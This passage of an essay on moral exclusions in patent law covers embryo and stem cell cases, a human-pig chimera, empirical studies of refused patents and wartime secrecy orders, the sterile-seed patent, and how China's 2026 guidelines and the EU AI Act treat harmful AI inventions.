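Brüstle could still claim nerve cells from sources other than human embryos. The Court also confirmed an exception in the directive's preamble for diagnosing or treating an embryo when this is useful to it. A drug that helped a damaged embryo survive might qualify, but a treatment that altered its genes could fall under the separate exclusion for changes to the germ line.

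The exception does not cover every method that leaves the embryo alive. Patent Docs' *EPO Clarifies Extent to Which Methods Involving Use of Human Embryos* (2013) describes a patent application for a method of obtaining stem cells from an embryo without destroying it. The applicant argued that this made the method acceptable under the WARF decision. The examiners disagreed because they gave most weight to whether the method had a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.

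### Embryos destroyed years earlier

Laboratories can keep a line of stem cells growing long after the original embryo was destroyed. In T 2221/10, summarised in the European Patent Office's *Scope of exception under Rule 28(c) EPC*, another applicant tried to patent ways to maintain these cells in culture. The applicant argued that laboratories could buy existing lines, so nobody needed to destroy another embryo.

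The board of appeal still refused the patent. Following the WARF decision, it counted every earlier step that was necessary for the invention, regardless of who had taken it or how long ago. The Court of Justice had also held in *Brüstle* that it did not matter if the destruction of the embryo happened long before anyone carried out the invention.

The case for refusal is weaker here than it was in WARF. Anyone who followed WARF's instructions from the beginning had to destroy an embryo. But if one embryo provides a line that 500 laboratories use for a decade, a better way to feed the cells may not cause any more embryos to be destroyed. The EPO normally ignores how an inventor developed an invention, yet here it refused a patent because an embryo had been destroyed before the applicant's work began.

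The best defence of the rule is that a more lenient one would be easy to exploit. A company could ask another laboratory to destroy the embryos and sell it the cells, then truthfully say that its own method destroyed none. Patents on later products might also encourage people to create new cell lines. Allowing only lines from before a fixed date would prevent both problems. German research law sets such a date for imported cells, but Europe's patent rules had none.

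### Eggs that cannot become people

International Stem Cell Corporation filed two British patent applications involving parthenotes, which are unfertilised eggs stimulated with chemicals or electricity to begin dividing. One covered stem cells from parthenotes and the other covered synthetic corneas made with such cells. The patent office refused both in 2012 because *Brüstle* had classified parthenotes as embryos.

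The company appealed to the High Court in London, which doubted this classification. A human parthenote lasts only about five days and reaches an early stage called a blastocyst. It cannot develop into a baby because it lacks the father's DNA needed to form tissues such as the placenta. The High Court asked the Court of Justice whether such an egg was still an embryo.

In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the written submissions in *Brüstle* had led it to believe that a parthenote could become a human being. This time, everyone who made submissions agreed that it could not. The Court held that an unfertilised egg counts as an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and left the British court to check whether the scientific evidence showed that parthenotes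 have that capacity.

The company could therefore seek patents on its stem cells and corneas, but only if they came from parthenotes that nobody had altered to overcome this limit. It had already amended its applications to exclude such alterations. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-364/13* (2014), the legal adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union had considered that an egg genetically altered so that it could become a human being would be an embryo. Minssen and Nordberg regard the Court's judgment as an important limit on *Brüstle*.

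Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, an invention that uses human stem cells can now also avoid the embryo exclusion if it works with cells from parthenotes and the application dates from 5 June 2003 or later. The applicant must delete any passages about using embryos or clearly mark them as not part of the invention. Two companies with the same invention could therefore get different results if one filed on 4 June 2003 and the other a day later.

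Scientists can also make induced pluripotent stem cells, which can form many kinds of tissue, from ordinary adult cells without using embryos. Potter Clarkson's *Comparing EPC Article 53(a) and US patent law in gene editing ethics* reports that disputes over embryos have become less common as such alternatives have become standard.

### The human-pig chimera

The list does not mention chimeras, but the reasoning behind it led to the rejection of the University of Minnesota's 2016 application for pigs with human blood and blood vessels. The university claimed the pigs, their early embryos and the method of making them. Scientists would disable both copies of the blood-forming gene ETV2 in a pig cell, move the cell's nucleus into a pig egg with its own nucleus removed, and stimulate the egg to divide. They would then add human stem cells to supply the missing blood system and place the embryo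 in a sow.

The human cells can still develop into many kinds of tissue when scientists add them, so some might end up in the pig's brain, eggs or sperm. The university argued that nobody had shown this happening.

The directive's preamble mentions chimeras made from human germ cells or totipotent cells, which can form a complete organism. The university argued that the preamble did not apply because it planned to use pluripotent cells, which can form any tissue of the body but not a whole organism. The board of appeal accepted that the preamble, read literally, did not cover these cells, but concluded that the legislators must have been worried about human cells reaching the brain or germ line, where they could give an animal human or human-like capabilities. Because pluripotent cells could also do this, the board held that the claimed chimeras offended human dignity.

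In its 2024 decision T 1553/22, the European Patent Office weighed scientific evidence about this risk. Researchers in one experiment injected ten human cells into each of several pig embryos and found between zero and thirty two days later. Another paper predicted that human cells would probably make up less than 1% of a human-mouse chimera, too few to cause the feared changes. The board gave that prediction little weight because the university's claims set no limit on the number of human cells. It found a "realistic possibility" that human cells would be in the brain or germ line, which is much weaker than finding that most such pigs would have them there.

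Researchers published ways of restricting the cells in 2023 and 2024, but the university could not rely on them because it had not shown that they were available in 2016. Its claims did not require any such safeguard, and the board did not decide whether claims that did would be acceptable. The patent firm HGF therefore advises applicants to describe in their applications how their inventions can avoid the excluded result.

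The board treated the chimera as another special case on the list, so medical benefits could not count. Under the general clause, it could have weighed the pigs' medical value against the risk. Meshaka (2025), in *The European Patent Office outlines a fragile ethical frontier*, welcomes the attention to human dignity but doubts that it will be a reliable limit, because economic and political pressure could change ethical standards. The decision also risks making the bans too broad. If a board can add to the list whenever it sees a similar purpose, inventors may lose the chance to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, even for kinds of invention that legislators never mentioned.

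### Lists and general clauses compared

A list gives more certainty in clear cases. An examiner who receives an application for cloning people can refuse it without surveying public opinion or predicting harm. In *Kingdom of the Netherlands v. European Parliament and Council* (2001), the Netherlands complained that the directive's general clause was too vague. The Court of Justice of the European Communities replied that countries needed some freedom to reflect their own cultures, and that the four examples limited this freedom. In *Brüstle*, the Court went further and held that countries had no discretion over the listed items.

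But the list gave companies that worked with parthenotes little certainty for sixteen years, because the meaning of "embryo" was unclear. The legislators left the term undefined in 1998, and the Court classified parthenotes as embryos in 2011, then revised that position in 2014.

Lists of specific bans also go out of date faster than general clauses. The legislators finished their list in 1998, the year WARF's inventor first grew human embryonic stem cells, and they did not foresee a chimera like Minnesota's. Their definition of cloning may also be out of date, because it covers processes for creating a person with the same nuclear genetic information as someone else. A clone with one deliberately altered gene might fall outside it, although the exclusion for germ-line changes would probably apply instead. A general clause can cover new techniques without an amendment, but someone then has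 to decide how morality applies to those techniques.

Redrafting an application to avoid the embryo exclusion is harder than under the rest of Article 53(a), where examiners consider mainly the uses that an application reveals. An applicant whose only method destroys embryos gains nothing by leaving that step out of the claims. Finding a different method can make a patent possible, which is a good result if the purpose of the exclusion is to protect embryos. The Minnesota case shows a drawback, because an applicant who thinks of a safeguard too late may not be able to add it. Potter Clarkson warns that the EPO is strict about new material in pending applications.

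A list also has a stronger claim to democratic authority than an examiner's idea of European morality. The elected European Parliament rejected one directive because it found the ethical provisions too weak, then approved another that contained the list. But according to *Patently Unsatisfactory*, the Netherlands voted against the second directive in the Council of Ministers, and Belgium and Italy abstained. The Dutch government then challenged the directive in court at its parliament's request, and lost. People in EPO countries outside the EU did not elect the European Parliament, and had a say only through their governments' representatives on the Administrative Council.

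The legislators also left the hardest question, what an embryo is, to judges. In *Brüstle*, the Court of Justice said that it was interpreting a law and would not consider questions of medicine or ethics. That is a reasonable description of a court's job, but its ruling still decided which organisms the directive protected. The legislators could have defined the word themselves, though they might have taken much longer to correct a mistake about parthenotes than the three years the court took.

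### Patents refused where research was legal

Critics of the embryo exclusion can point out that refusing a patent did not protect embryos from research. The United Kingdom licensed research on embryos less than fourteen days old. Germany made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own preservation, but allowed approved research on some imported stem cells. The cells had to have existed before May 2007 and come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, whose donors had not been paid. The *Brüstle* ruling changed none of these laws. BioWorld reports that the UK Medical Research Council still planned to spend £130 million on stem cell and regenerative medicine research over the four years after the ruling, although one of the council's directors expected it to discourage investment by industry.

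The bans also raise a problem under world trade law. TRIPS lets a country exclude an invention from patenting on moral grounds only when it is necessary to prevent the invention's commercial exploitation. Porter reads this to mean that a country cannot claim such a necessity while it allows the product to be sold. In the WARF decision, the Enlarged Board held that the embryo exclusion complied with TRIPS because carrying out the invention would itself offend morality. It declined to consider whether it mattered that some European countries permitted the research.

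The Court of Justice has answered the broader objection by pointing out that the directive governs only patents, while other laws determine what research scientists may do. A government can also tolerate an activity without rewarding it. The EU took roughly this position in its own research budget. In 2006, the Commission confirmed it would not fund projects that destroyed embryos, but this did not rule out funding later work on the resulting stem cells.

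The patent exclusion also covered later work that depended on cells from destroyed embryos. Until the Court's 2014 ruling allowed patents on work using cells from parthenotes, European taxpayers could help pay for research on an existing cell line and the EPO could then refuse to patent the results.

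## What happened after patents were refused or granted

Scientists and companies protested when the EPO refused WARF's stem cell claims in 2004, and again when the Court of Justice ruled against Brüstle in 2011. Zielinska reports in *No European Patents for Stem Cells* that some industry observers expected the Brüstle ruling to drive research abroad. Few researchers have checked whether it did. Those who have studied refusals count patents, papers and citations because databases record these, while nobody records the harm that a refused patent prevented.

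### Stem cell patents after Europe's refusals

The closest thing to a test comes from Israel, whose biotechnology companies sell mainly abroad and so have reason to care about European law. *The Ripple Effect of Intellectual Property Policy* (Bregman-Eschet, Bar-Ziv and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,047 stem cell patent families belonging to Israeli organisations. A family is all the filings that protect one invention in different countries. Its data track applications to the American patent office, the EPO and the international filing system up to 2011. Applications peaked in 2001, dipped, recovered in 2004 and 2005, and then fell in almost every year. Meanwhile, international applications across all fields of technology rose steadily, and Israeli scientists published more and more papers on stem cells.

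Bregman-Eschet and colleagues conclude that the 2004 refusal deterred private investors, who need the prospect of sales, more than universities, which can rely on grants. They also think its effect extended far beyond what was refused. Filings also fell in the United States, where embryonic stem cells could still be patented, and fewer than 5% of the patent families mentioned human embryonic stem cells at all.

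But if 95% of the inventions had no obvious connection to the refusal, something else may explain the fall. In 2006 Japanese scientists announced the first induced pluripotent stem cells, which changed what many laboratories worked on, and the financial crisis of 2008 made it harder for small companies to raise money. The comparison with all other technology rules out a general decline in patenting but not a slump in biotechnology. Bregman-Eschet and colleagues concede that they cannot isolate the effect of any one rule because Europe and America changed so many within a few years. Their data end in the year of the Brüstle ruling, too early to show its effect.

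A similar exclusion in China did not stop people from applying for patents. From 2006, Chinese examination guidelines treated human embryonic stem cells, and methods of preparing them, as unpatentable on moral grounds. *From strict moral standards to ethical neutrality* counts 9,292 applications in the field by June 2019, more than in any other country, of which only 246 had been "effectively licensed". Some of the others were presumably still pending or had failed for ordinary technical reasons. Chinese local governments were also subsidising patent applications at the time.

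None of these studies compares European investment or clinical trials before and after the two rulings. *Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation* suggests only that moral concerns "potentially limited" commercial use of the cells in the European Union. *Patenting embyronic stem cells*, a student thesis based on patent searches and interviews in Britain and the Benelux countries, concludes that there were many misconceptions about the ruling's influence. Genethique's *Research into human embryo stem cells* reports that Europe's decisions delayed commercial treatments and steered researchers towards induced pluripotent cells. But researchers had other reasons to switch, since those cells can come from the patient who needs them.

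The harm that European legislators had in mind was the destruction of embryos, and none of these studies counts embryos.

### Stem cell research without federal money

The United States did roughly the reverse of Europe. WARF kept its American patents, but in August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to lines that already existed. About twenty lines qualified, according to Bregman-Eschet and colleagues, and laboratories that also used newer lines had to keep separate rooms and equipment for them, and sometimes separate staff.

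Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure what happened after the funding limits. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite the paper that reported it, so Furman and colleagues counted how often American and foreign authors cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became prominent at about the same time and faced no new restrictions. If American authors fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding limits were the likely cause.

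American follow-on research on stem cells was about 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007, relative to foreign research and to the pattern in RNA interference. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, apparently by finding other sponsors, and Americans who worked with foreign co-authors fell behind less than those who did not. New Jersey and California both approved funding for stem cell research in 2004, but little state funding had arrived when the recovery began.

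The method misses research that did not build on the 16 papers. It can also exaggerate the American loss, because it measures American work against foreign work. If a scientist in Boston handed a project to a partner in Singapore, the American count would fall and the foreign count would rise, even though the same experiment took place. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in stem cell research worldwide relative to research on RNA interference, which would be consistent with a good deal of such shifting.

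A grant pays for salaries and equipment before anyone knows whether an experiment will work, so a university laboratory that loses one may have to stop immediately. A patent, by contrast, earns nothing until somebody sells or licenses the invention, perhaps ten years later. Losing a patent may hardly matter to a professor who wants to publish, but it matters a great deal to an investor who would have to pay for clinical trials.

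The American figures are poor evidence of what refusing a patent would do. Other sponsors can replace a lost grant, as some did after 2001, but only a patent office can grant a patent. Refusing a patent also lets competitors copy the invention, which withdrawing a grant does not do. The figures do show that scientists with money and connections can work around a restriction within a few years, even when it takes away funds they were counting on.

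### The amount and direction of invention

A few European countries had no patent law for part of the nineteenth century. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) compares their inventions with those of other countries, using the catalogues of the world fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues describe 32,952 exhibits, whether patented or not, so they cover inventions from countries that granted no patents. Switzerland had no patent law at the time of either fair, Denmark had none in 1851, and the Netherlands had none in 1876.

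In 1851 Switzerland, which had no patents, brought more exhibits per head to London than all but one other country, and exhibits from countries without patents won more than their share of medals. If patents were the only way to profit from an invention, inventors in these countries would have earned nothing, and we would expect the countries to have had almost nothing to exhibit.

Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of invention, but strong evidence that they influenced its direction. At the 1851 exhibition in London, scientific instruments made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents, compared with at most a seventh from other countries. Countries without patents also showed relatively few machines. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing grew from 11% to 37% of Dutch exhibits. Makers of food and instruments could keep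 their methods secret, and only about 10% of the instruments shown in London were patented. Manufacturing machinery is harder to keep secret once it is on sale, and close to 40% of it was patented.

Even where patents were available, most inventors did not use them. In *Innovation without Patents* (2012), Moser reports that 89% of British exhibits in 1851 had no patent.

It is hard to generalise from three small countries, and the Swiss had made fine watches long before 1851. National committees also chose the exhibits, so their preferences may explain some of the Dutch change. Foreign patents were prohibitively expensive then, so the patent law of an inventor's own country mattered more than it does now, when a Swiss company can earn most of its income under American patents. Excluding some inventions from patents on moral grounds also differs from having no patents at all, because inventors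 can move to a neighbouring field where patents are still available.

From 1940, the US patent office could issue secrecy orders, which froze a patent application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, on roughly one application in 25, for inventions such as radar, code machines and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled almost all of them on 30 November 1945 and left fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

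*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared companies that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order, by the share of their wartime patent applications placed under such orders. The estimates imply that a company with all of its applications in a field under secrecy orders became about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a company with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The effect was much stronger for companies with fewer than twenty pre-war patents, while larger companies and those doing research for the government showed no clear change.

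Gross cannot be sure whether the affected companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents, but leans towards the first explanation. Small companies reacted most, whereas large companies would be expected to switch more readily from patents to trade secrets. Total invention may not have suffered much, since the fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

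Secrecy orders also seem to have delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

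A secrecy order is harsher than a refusal on moral grounds, because an inventor who is refused a patent can still sell the invention. But the wartime orders were milder in one respect, since most of the inventors eventually got their patents. The companies' reaction fits the earlier argument that refusals deter people only if they are predictable, because a company that had several radar applications frozen could guess what would happen to the next one.

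### Secrecy and later use

The wartime secrecy orders also held back other inventors, who could not read about the secret inventions. Applications filed in 1940 that received an order took about two and a half years longer to become patents than similar ones that did not, while those filed in 1945 were hardly delayed. Gross used this difference to measure the effect of time spent in secret. Among companies and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for trends in each field. The difference was clear in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy held back follow-on work for a few years but not permanently.

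There is good evidence that wartime secrecy orders kept inventions from appearing in print. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of wartime patents through later patents and the books scanned by Google. Words from secret patents became more common than words from the other patents only from 1945, when the patent office lifted the orders. This does not establish whether the orders kept inventions from spies. Soviet agents obtained designs for the atomic bomb, whose patents Gross leaves out of the study. Gross also does not measure whether secrecy saved any lives, which was its purpose.

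Gene patents allow a different comparison, because the public could read about these inventions whether or not they were patented. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in granted and refused American applications to later scientific research and commercial investment involving the same genes. They compared these two groups because comparing patented genes with all other genes would have been misleading, since the patented ones already looked more valuable before anyone patented them. They also used the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck.

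On average, a patent had no important effect on follow-on work in either comparison. Work on a gene neither jumped nor fell after a refusal, whereas use of the surveillance tool in the earlier example jumped. But an average can hide large effects in particular cases, such as Myriad's restrictions on cancer testing, and research on a gene is only a rough guide to sales of a finished product.

The gene study also does not measure whether the prospect of refusal deters research, which is the effect that moral exclusions mostly rely on. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) separates three questions: how publishing inventions affects research, how stronger patents affect investment in new technologies, and how patents on existing technologies affect the people who build on them. Sampat and Williams answer the third. Every applicant they studied had already done the work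 and hoped for a patent, so they cannot say how many would have avoided the work if a refusal had been certain.

A government may want less follow-on research on a dangerous technology. Gross counts the reduction as a loss, because most wartime inventions also had peaceful uses. Citation counts alone cannot show whether the reduction was good or bad, since a safer chemical plant and a deadlier weapon each add one to the total.

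### The patent on sterile seeds

The public objected to sterile-seed technology after the patent office had granted a patent on it. On 3 March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton-seed company, received a US patent on a way to make crops whose seeds would not grow. Before selling its seed, the company would soak it in the antibiotic tetracycline to trigger a genetic switch. The plants would grow normally, but late in the season they would produce a toxin that killed the embryos in their seeds, so farmers could sell the harvest but not replant it.

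The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a campaign group based in Canada, called the method "Terminator technology". It warned that poor farmers who saved their own seed would become dependent on seed companies, and that pollen from the crops might make some seeds in neighbouring fields sterile. Supporters replied that companies would invest more in improving crops if farmers could not copy them, and that sterility would keep engineered genes from spreading to other plants. The protests grew after Monsanto announced in May 1998 that it planned to buy Delta and Pine Land.

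In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that the company would not sell sterile seeds. In May 2000 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of such crops until there was adequate scientific evidence about them. People usually call this a moratorium, although it is not legally binding and the United States has never joined the convention. Monsanto's promise did not cover genetic switches that controlled other traits and left the seeds fertile. Even so, sterile seeds of this kind have never reached the market.

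Bagley objects to granting patents first and asking questions later. That happened here, but the patent did not commit anyone to selling the seeds, and opponents acted in time to prevent their sale without getting the patent revoked.

Refusing the patent would probably have achieved less. Farmers cannot copy sterile seeds by replanting them, so the company needed a patent only against rival seed producers. It could have expected to make money from the seeds without one, particularly if rivals took several years to develop their own.

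Publishing the patent helped the campaign, but was not enough by itself. An international version of the application had been public since 1996 and had attracted little attention. People noticed the grant, which the owners announced themselves. Campaigners could then point to a document that named a government department as co-owner and explained how the method worked. They had this evidence years before any seeds were ready for sale, when the owners could still give up the technology without losing much. If Delta and Pine Land had expected a refusal, it might have kept the method secret, and the protests might have begun only when farmers found that their seeds would not grow.

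Monsanto was also unusually easy to pressure. It sold to farmers, who could buy from someone else, and was already struggling with European hostility to genetically modified food. The patent's publication would have been less useful to campaigners against a company whose only customer was a secret police force. Since nobody ever sold the seeds, there is no way to measure how much harm the campaign prevented, or how much engineered pollen the seeds would have kept from spreading.

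## How patent offices treat harmful AI inventions

Campaigners objected to sterile seeds only after the American patent office had granted the patent. Since 1 January 2026, Chinese examiners have had instructions to check AI inventions for legal and ethical faults before granting a patent. European and American examiners have no special moral rule for AI and apply the general tests of their patent systems.

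### China's rule for AI inventions

Article 5 of China's patent law bars patents on inventions that violate the law, violate social morality or harm the public interest. This makes illegality a separate ground, whereas the test in *Lowell v. Lewis* and the European Patent Convention was harm to society or morality. Xu (2026) explains in *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* that examiners used to apply the illegality ground mainly to products and methods that were criminal in themselves or led directly to a crime, such as gambling machines and ways to forge documents. They treated human cloning as immoral, and products that might disable people as harmful to the public interest.

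In *人工智能时代科技伦理的专利法回应*, an article on how patent law should respond to the ethics of AI, Liu (2025) argues that patent law's ethical rules gradually fell out of use as patents spread to contested fields such as business methods and gene sequences.

The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which runs the patent office, published revisions to its patent examination guidelines in November 2025 in *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定*. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) provides an English translation. The new section 6.1.1 applies Article 5 to inventions that contain algorithms or business methods. Examiners must refuse a patent if the invention's data collection, label management, rule setting or recommendations include anything illegal, immoral or harmful to the public interest. Labels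 are tags that developers attach to data, such as a person's age or occupation.

The section directs examiners to stages they might otherwise overlook, though the law did not change. A Chinese examiner can object to how an AI system gathers its data even if the finished system does nothing objectionable, whereas the EPO normally ignores how an inventor developed an invention.

According to CGTN's *China to tighten ethical review of AI patents* (2025), the CNIPA official Jiang Tong said that the revision also sets requirements for describing how developers build and train a model, because outsiders often cannot see how AI models work. These requirements could undermine the ethical rule, since applicants who must reveal more, and who may lose the patent over what they reveal, have two reasons to keep the method secret.

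### The mattress and the car

CNIPA illustrates the section with two hypothetical patent applications. One is for a system that helps shopping malls sell mattresses. A camera on the display films each customer, and software adjusts the image of the face to a standard position, extracts its features and identifies the customer. A server then analyses the data to find the customer's "true preferences" and reports them to the business.

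This application fails because the invention breaks the law. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when public safety requires them, and only with prominent signs. Using the images for any other purpose requires each person's separate consent. The system was meant to help sell mattresses, which is not a public safety purpose, and CNIPA concluded that it clearly captured customers' faces without their knowledge.

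The claim does not mention consent. A shop could put up a sign, ask each customer for consent and still use the invention as claimed. CNIPA held the omission against the applicant, who had not shown that the data collection was lawful. In the Plant Genetic Systems case, the EPO instead put the burden of proof on the opponent, Greenpeace, which lost because it could not prove that the crops would do harm.

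The other application is for a method of building an emergency decision model for self-driving cars. Developers train a neural network on past emergencies in which a vehicle could not avoid an obstacle. The inputs include the vehicle's speed, the distance and movement of obstacles, and the age and gender of pedestrians. The output is the path the vehicle took. When a collision is unavoidable, the trained model selects the vehicle's path, which determines who is hit.

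CNIPA refuses this invention on grounds of social morality and cites no statute. It reasons that human lives have equal value regardless of age or gender, and that the public believes this too. It adds that a car that chose between people by age or gender would reinforce prejudice and damage trust in technology and social order.

The claim contains no rule that the car should spare children or sacrifice the old. The model would copy whatever pattern was in the records, and its developers might not know what that pattern was. CNIPA objects to letting age and gender influence the decision at all. This makes the examiner's job much easier, because the objectionable inputs are in the claim and the examiner doesn't have to predict how the car will behave.

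The mattress example is harder to reconcile with world trade law. Under Article 27.2 of TRIPS, a legal ban alone cannot justify refusing a patent, and China's implementing regulations contain a similar rule. The only reason CNIPA gives for refusing the mattress system is that it breaks a privacy law, and that law allows the same system if customers consent. CNIPA could argue that illegality is not the only reason for the refusal, because the privacy law protects people's dignity and safety, but it does not make this argument in the published example.

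### Refusals and redrafting

No refusal under section 6.1.1 appears to have become public in the rule's first eleven months. This is only weak evidence that examiners are not using the rule, because an applicant who receives an objection can amend the application or quietly drop it, and many applications filed since January 2026 will still be waiting for an examiner.

Advice published by applicants' lawyers is better evidence of how applicants will respond. The first tip in Kilpatrick's *China's Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI*, written for Americans who file in China, is to add a short statement about privacy and fairness to every AI-related specification. Xu, who works for the Chinese firm Kangxin Partners, recommends stating where the data came from, how the system asks people for consent and whether it removes identifying details. Xu adds that applicants need not put all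 of this in the claims, because examiners also read the specification.

A patent's scope can depend on where the applicant puts the consent step. If the mattress company changes its claim to cover only a system that starts filming after the customer presses a button to agree, it gives up its rights over the covert version. If it describes the button only in the specification, as one example of how the system might work, the claim may still cover both versions. That description satisfies the examiner, even though the shop can leave the button out.

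Some redrafting would improve the technology. An engineer who has to describe a consent step may decide to build one, and a developer who reads that age and gender are unacceptable inputs may remove them. But the car company could also replace those two inputs with camera images. A neural network might then learn to treat short and tall pedestrians differently, so age would still affect its decisions even though the application never mentioned it.

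In Xu's view, software that labels people as suspects because of their skin tone, region or clothes would be discriminatory, but software that applies the same label after analysing facial muscle movements and checking a database would be ethically acceptable. This is one attorney's reading, not CNIPA's, but an applicant could follow it and still patent a system that treats innocent people as suspects. Wernick notes that the science behind reading emotions from faces is dubious, and that a false match can draw an innocent person into criminal proceedings.

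China also regulates the use of face recognition directly, through the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since June 2025. Rules of this kind apply to a shop that secretly films its customers whether or not anyone holds a patent on the system.

### The EU's prohibited AI practices

The European Union put its moral limits on AI in a law on sale and use, and did not change patent law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans companies from selling certain AI systems or putting them into service, and bans anyone from using them in the prohibited way (EU AI Act, *Prohibited AI Practices*). The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. An amendment in July 2026 added two more (*Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*), which have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act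 ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

| Prohibited AI practice | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions likely to cause significant harm | Lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm | Lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising |
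| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts |
| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | No specific exception |
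| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some law enforcement work |
| Identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement | Narrow purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
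| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Legally authorised work, such as criminal investigations |

The street camera that estimates ethnicity could fall under the ban on inferring race from biometric data. If a police force used it, the exception for law enforcement might apply.

The two new bans respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. An image generator can produce such pictures even if its developer never intended it, so legislators had to decide how responsible the developer was. Under the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not release a system intended to make this material. It also may not release a general image generator that people could foreseeably and repeatedly use to make the material without taking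 reasonable precautions, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, or blocking certain outputs.

Two companies could therefore release the same image generator, one legally with good filters and the other illegally without them. A patent examiner who saw only a claim to the generator could not tell the companies apart. The preamble also states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. European legislators chose to restrict release and use rather than development of the underlying capability, even for some of the most harmful uses of AI.

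### Why a ban does not settle the patent question

In *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI* (October 2025), Andreas Engel of Heidelberg University and David Faber of the firm Gramm, Lins & Partner find that the AI Act's bans do not automatically prevent the prohibited practices from being patented. They reach this conclusion even though the Act's preamble justifies the bans by appealing to human dignity, freedom and equality, which are close to the values behind the morality exclusion.

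Engel and Faber start from Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, under which a legal prohibition is not enough by itself to exclude an invention. They then point out that most of the AI Act's bans have exceptions, so a company could legally exploit many of the inventions the bans cover. For example, a system that reads emotions is illegal in a classroom but may be legal if it warns that a pilot is falling asleep. Engel and Faber also count the exceptions in the balancing test, because the exceptions show that the invention can be useful.

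The AI Act's research exemptions are another reason. They cover systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a system goes on sale. Engel and Faber argue that some of this exempt activity would count as commercial exploitation under patent law. For example, a company might sell a prohibited kind of system to a university that uses it only for experiments.

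Engel and Faber still want examiners to consider each application separately, based on the intended use it reveals. If an application describes a prohibited use, the applicant may have to remove it, and they expect applicants to use disclaimers, statements that exclude something from a patent. In the full German article, *Die Patentfähigkeit verbotener Praktiken im KI-Bereich* (2025), they conclude that the AI Act's restrictions are enough to enforce the values behind the bans. That is true only if the authorities enforce those restrictions.

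A disclaimer can also have the odd effect of leaving the harmful use open to anyone under patent law. Suppose a company patents emotion-reading software but disclaims its use in schools. The company can now sue a rival that sells the software to airlines, but not one that sells it to schools. Only the AI Act bars the sales to schools.

Engel and Faber are right that a ban with exceptions cannot decide every application. But an exception means only that some use is legal, and that may not be the use in the application. If an inventor describes only a system that scores pupils' attentiveness from their faces, the example of the sleepy pilot is irrelevant. The new ban on child sexual abuse material, which came after their article, is a clearer example. It has an exception for criminal investigations, but an application for a system designed to produce such material for sale would almost certainly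 fail the abhorrence test, regardless of the AI Act.

### Faces taken from the internet

The hardest case for Engel and Faber is the ban on AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or surveillance footage. The American company Clearview AI built a face-search service for police from billions of online photographs and received a US patent in 2022. Engel and Faber found that the scraping ban was the only one without a specific exception, so a European inventor of such a database would have none to point to.

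They therefore rely on the general exemption for research, which gives them only weak support here. In the dispute over the injection for killing animals, the EPO's board of appeal looked at the normal use indicated in the patent. If an application describes a service that lets paying customers identify strangers, research is not its normal use. A university might buy the database, but that possibility is little evidence of how the invention will make money.

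It is uncertain whether an examiner would refuse the application. The ban has no specific exceptions, which suggests that European legislators saw no good reason to build such a database. This is better evidence of European norms than the opinion polls that Greenpeace offered. But a legal prohibition is not enough under Article 53(a), which requires a breach of ordre public or morality. Many people dislike having their photographs collected without permission, but perhaps not strongly enough to make a patent "inconceivable", as the abhorrence test requires. An opponent might do better to argue from human dignity, as the board did in the human-pig case.

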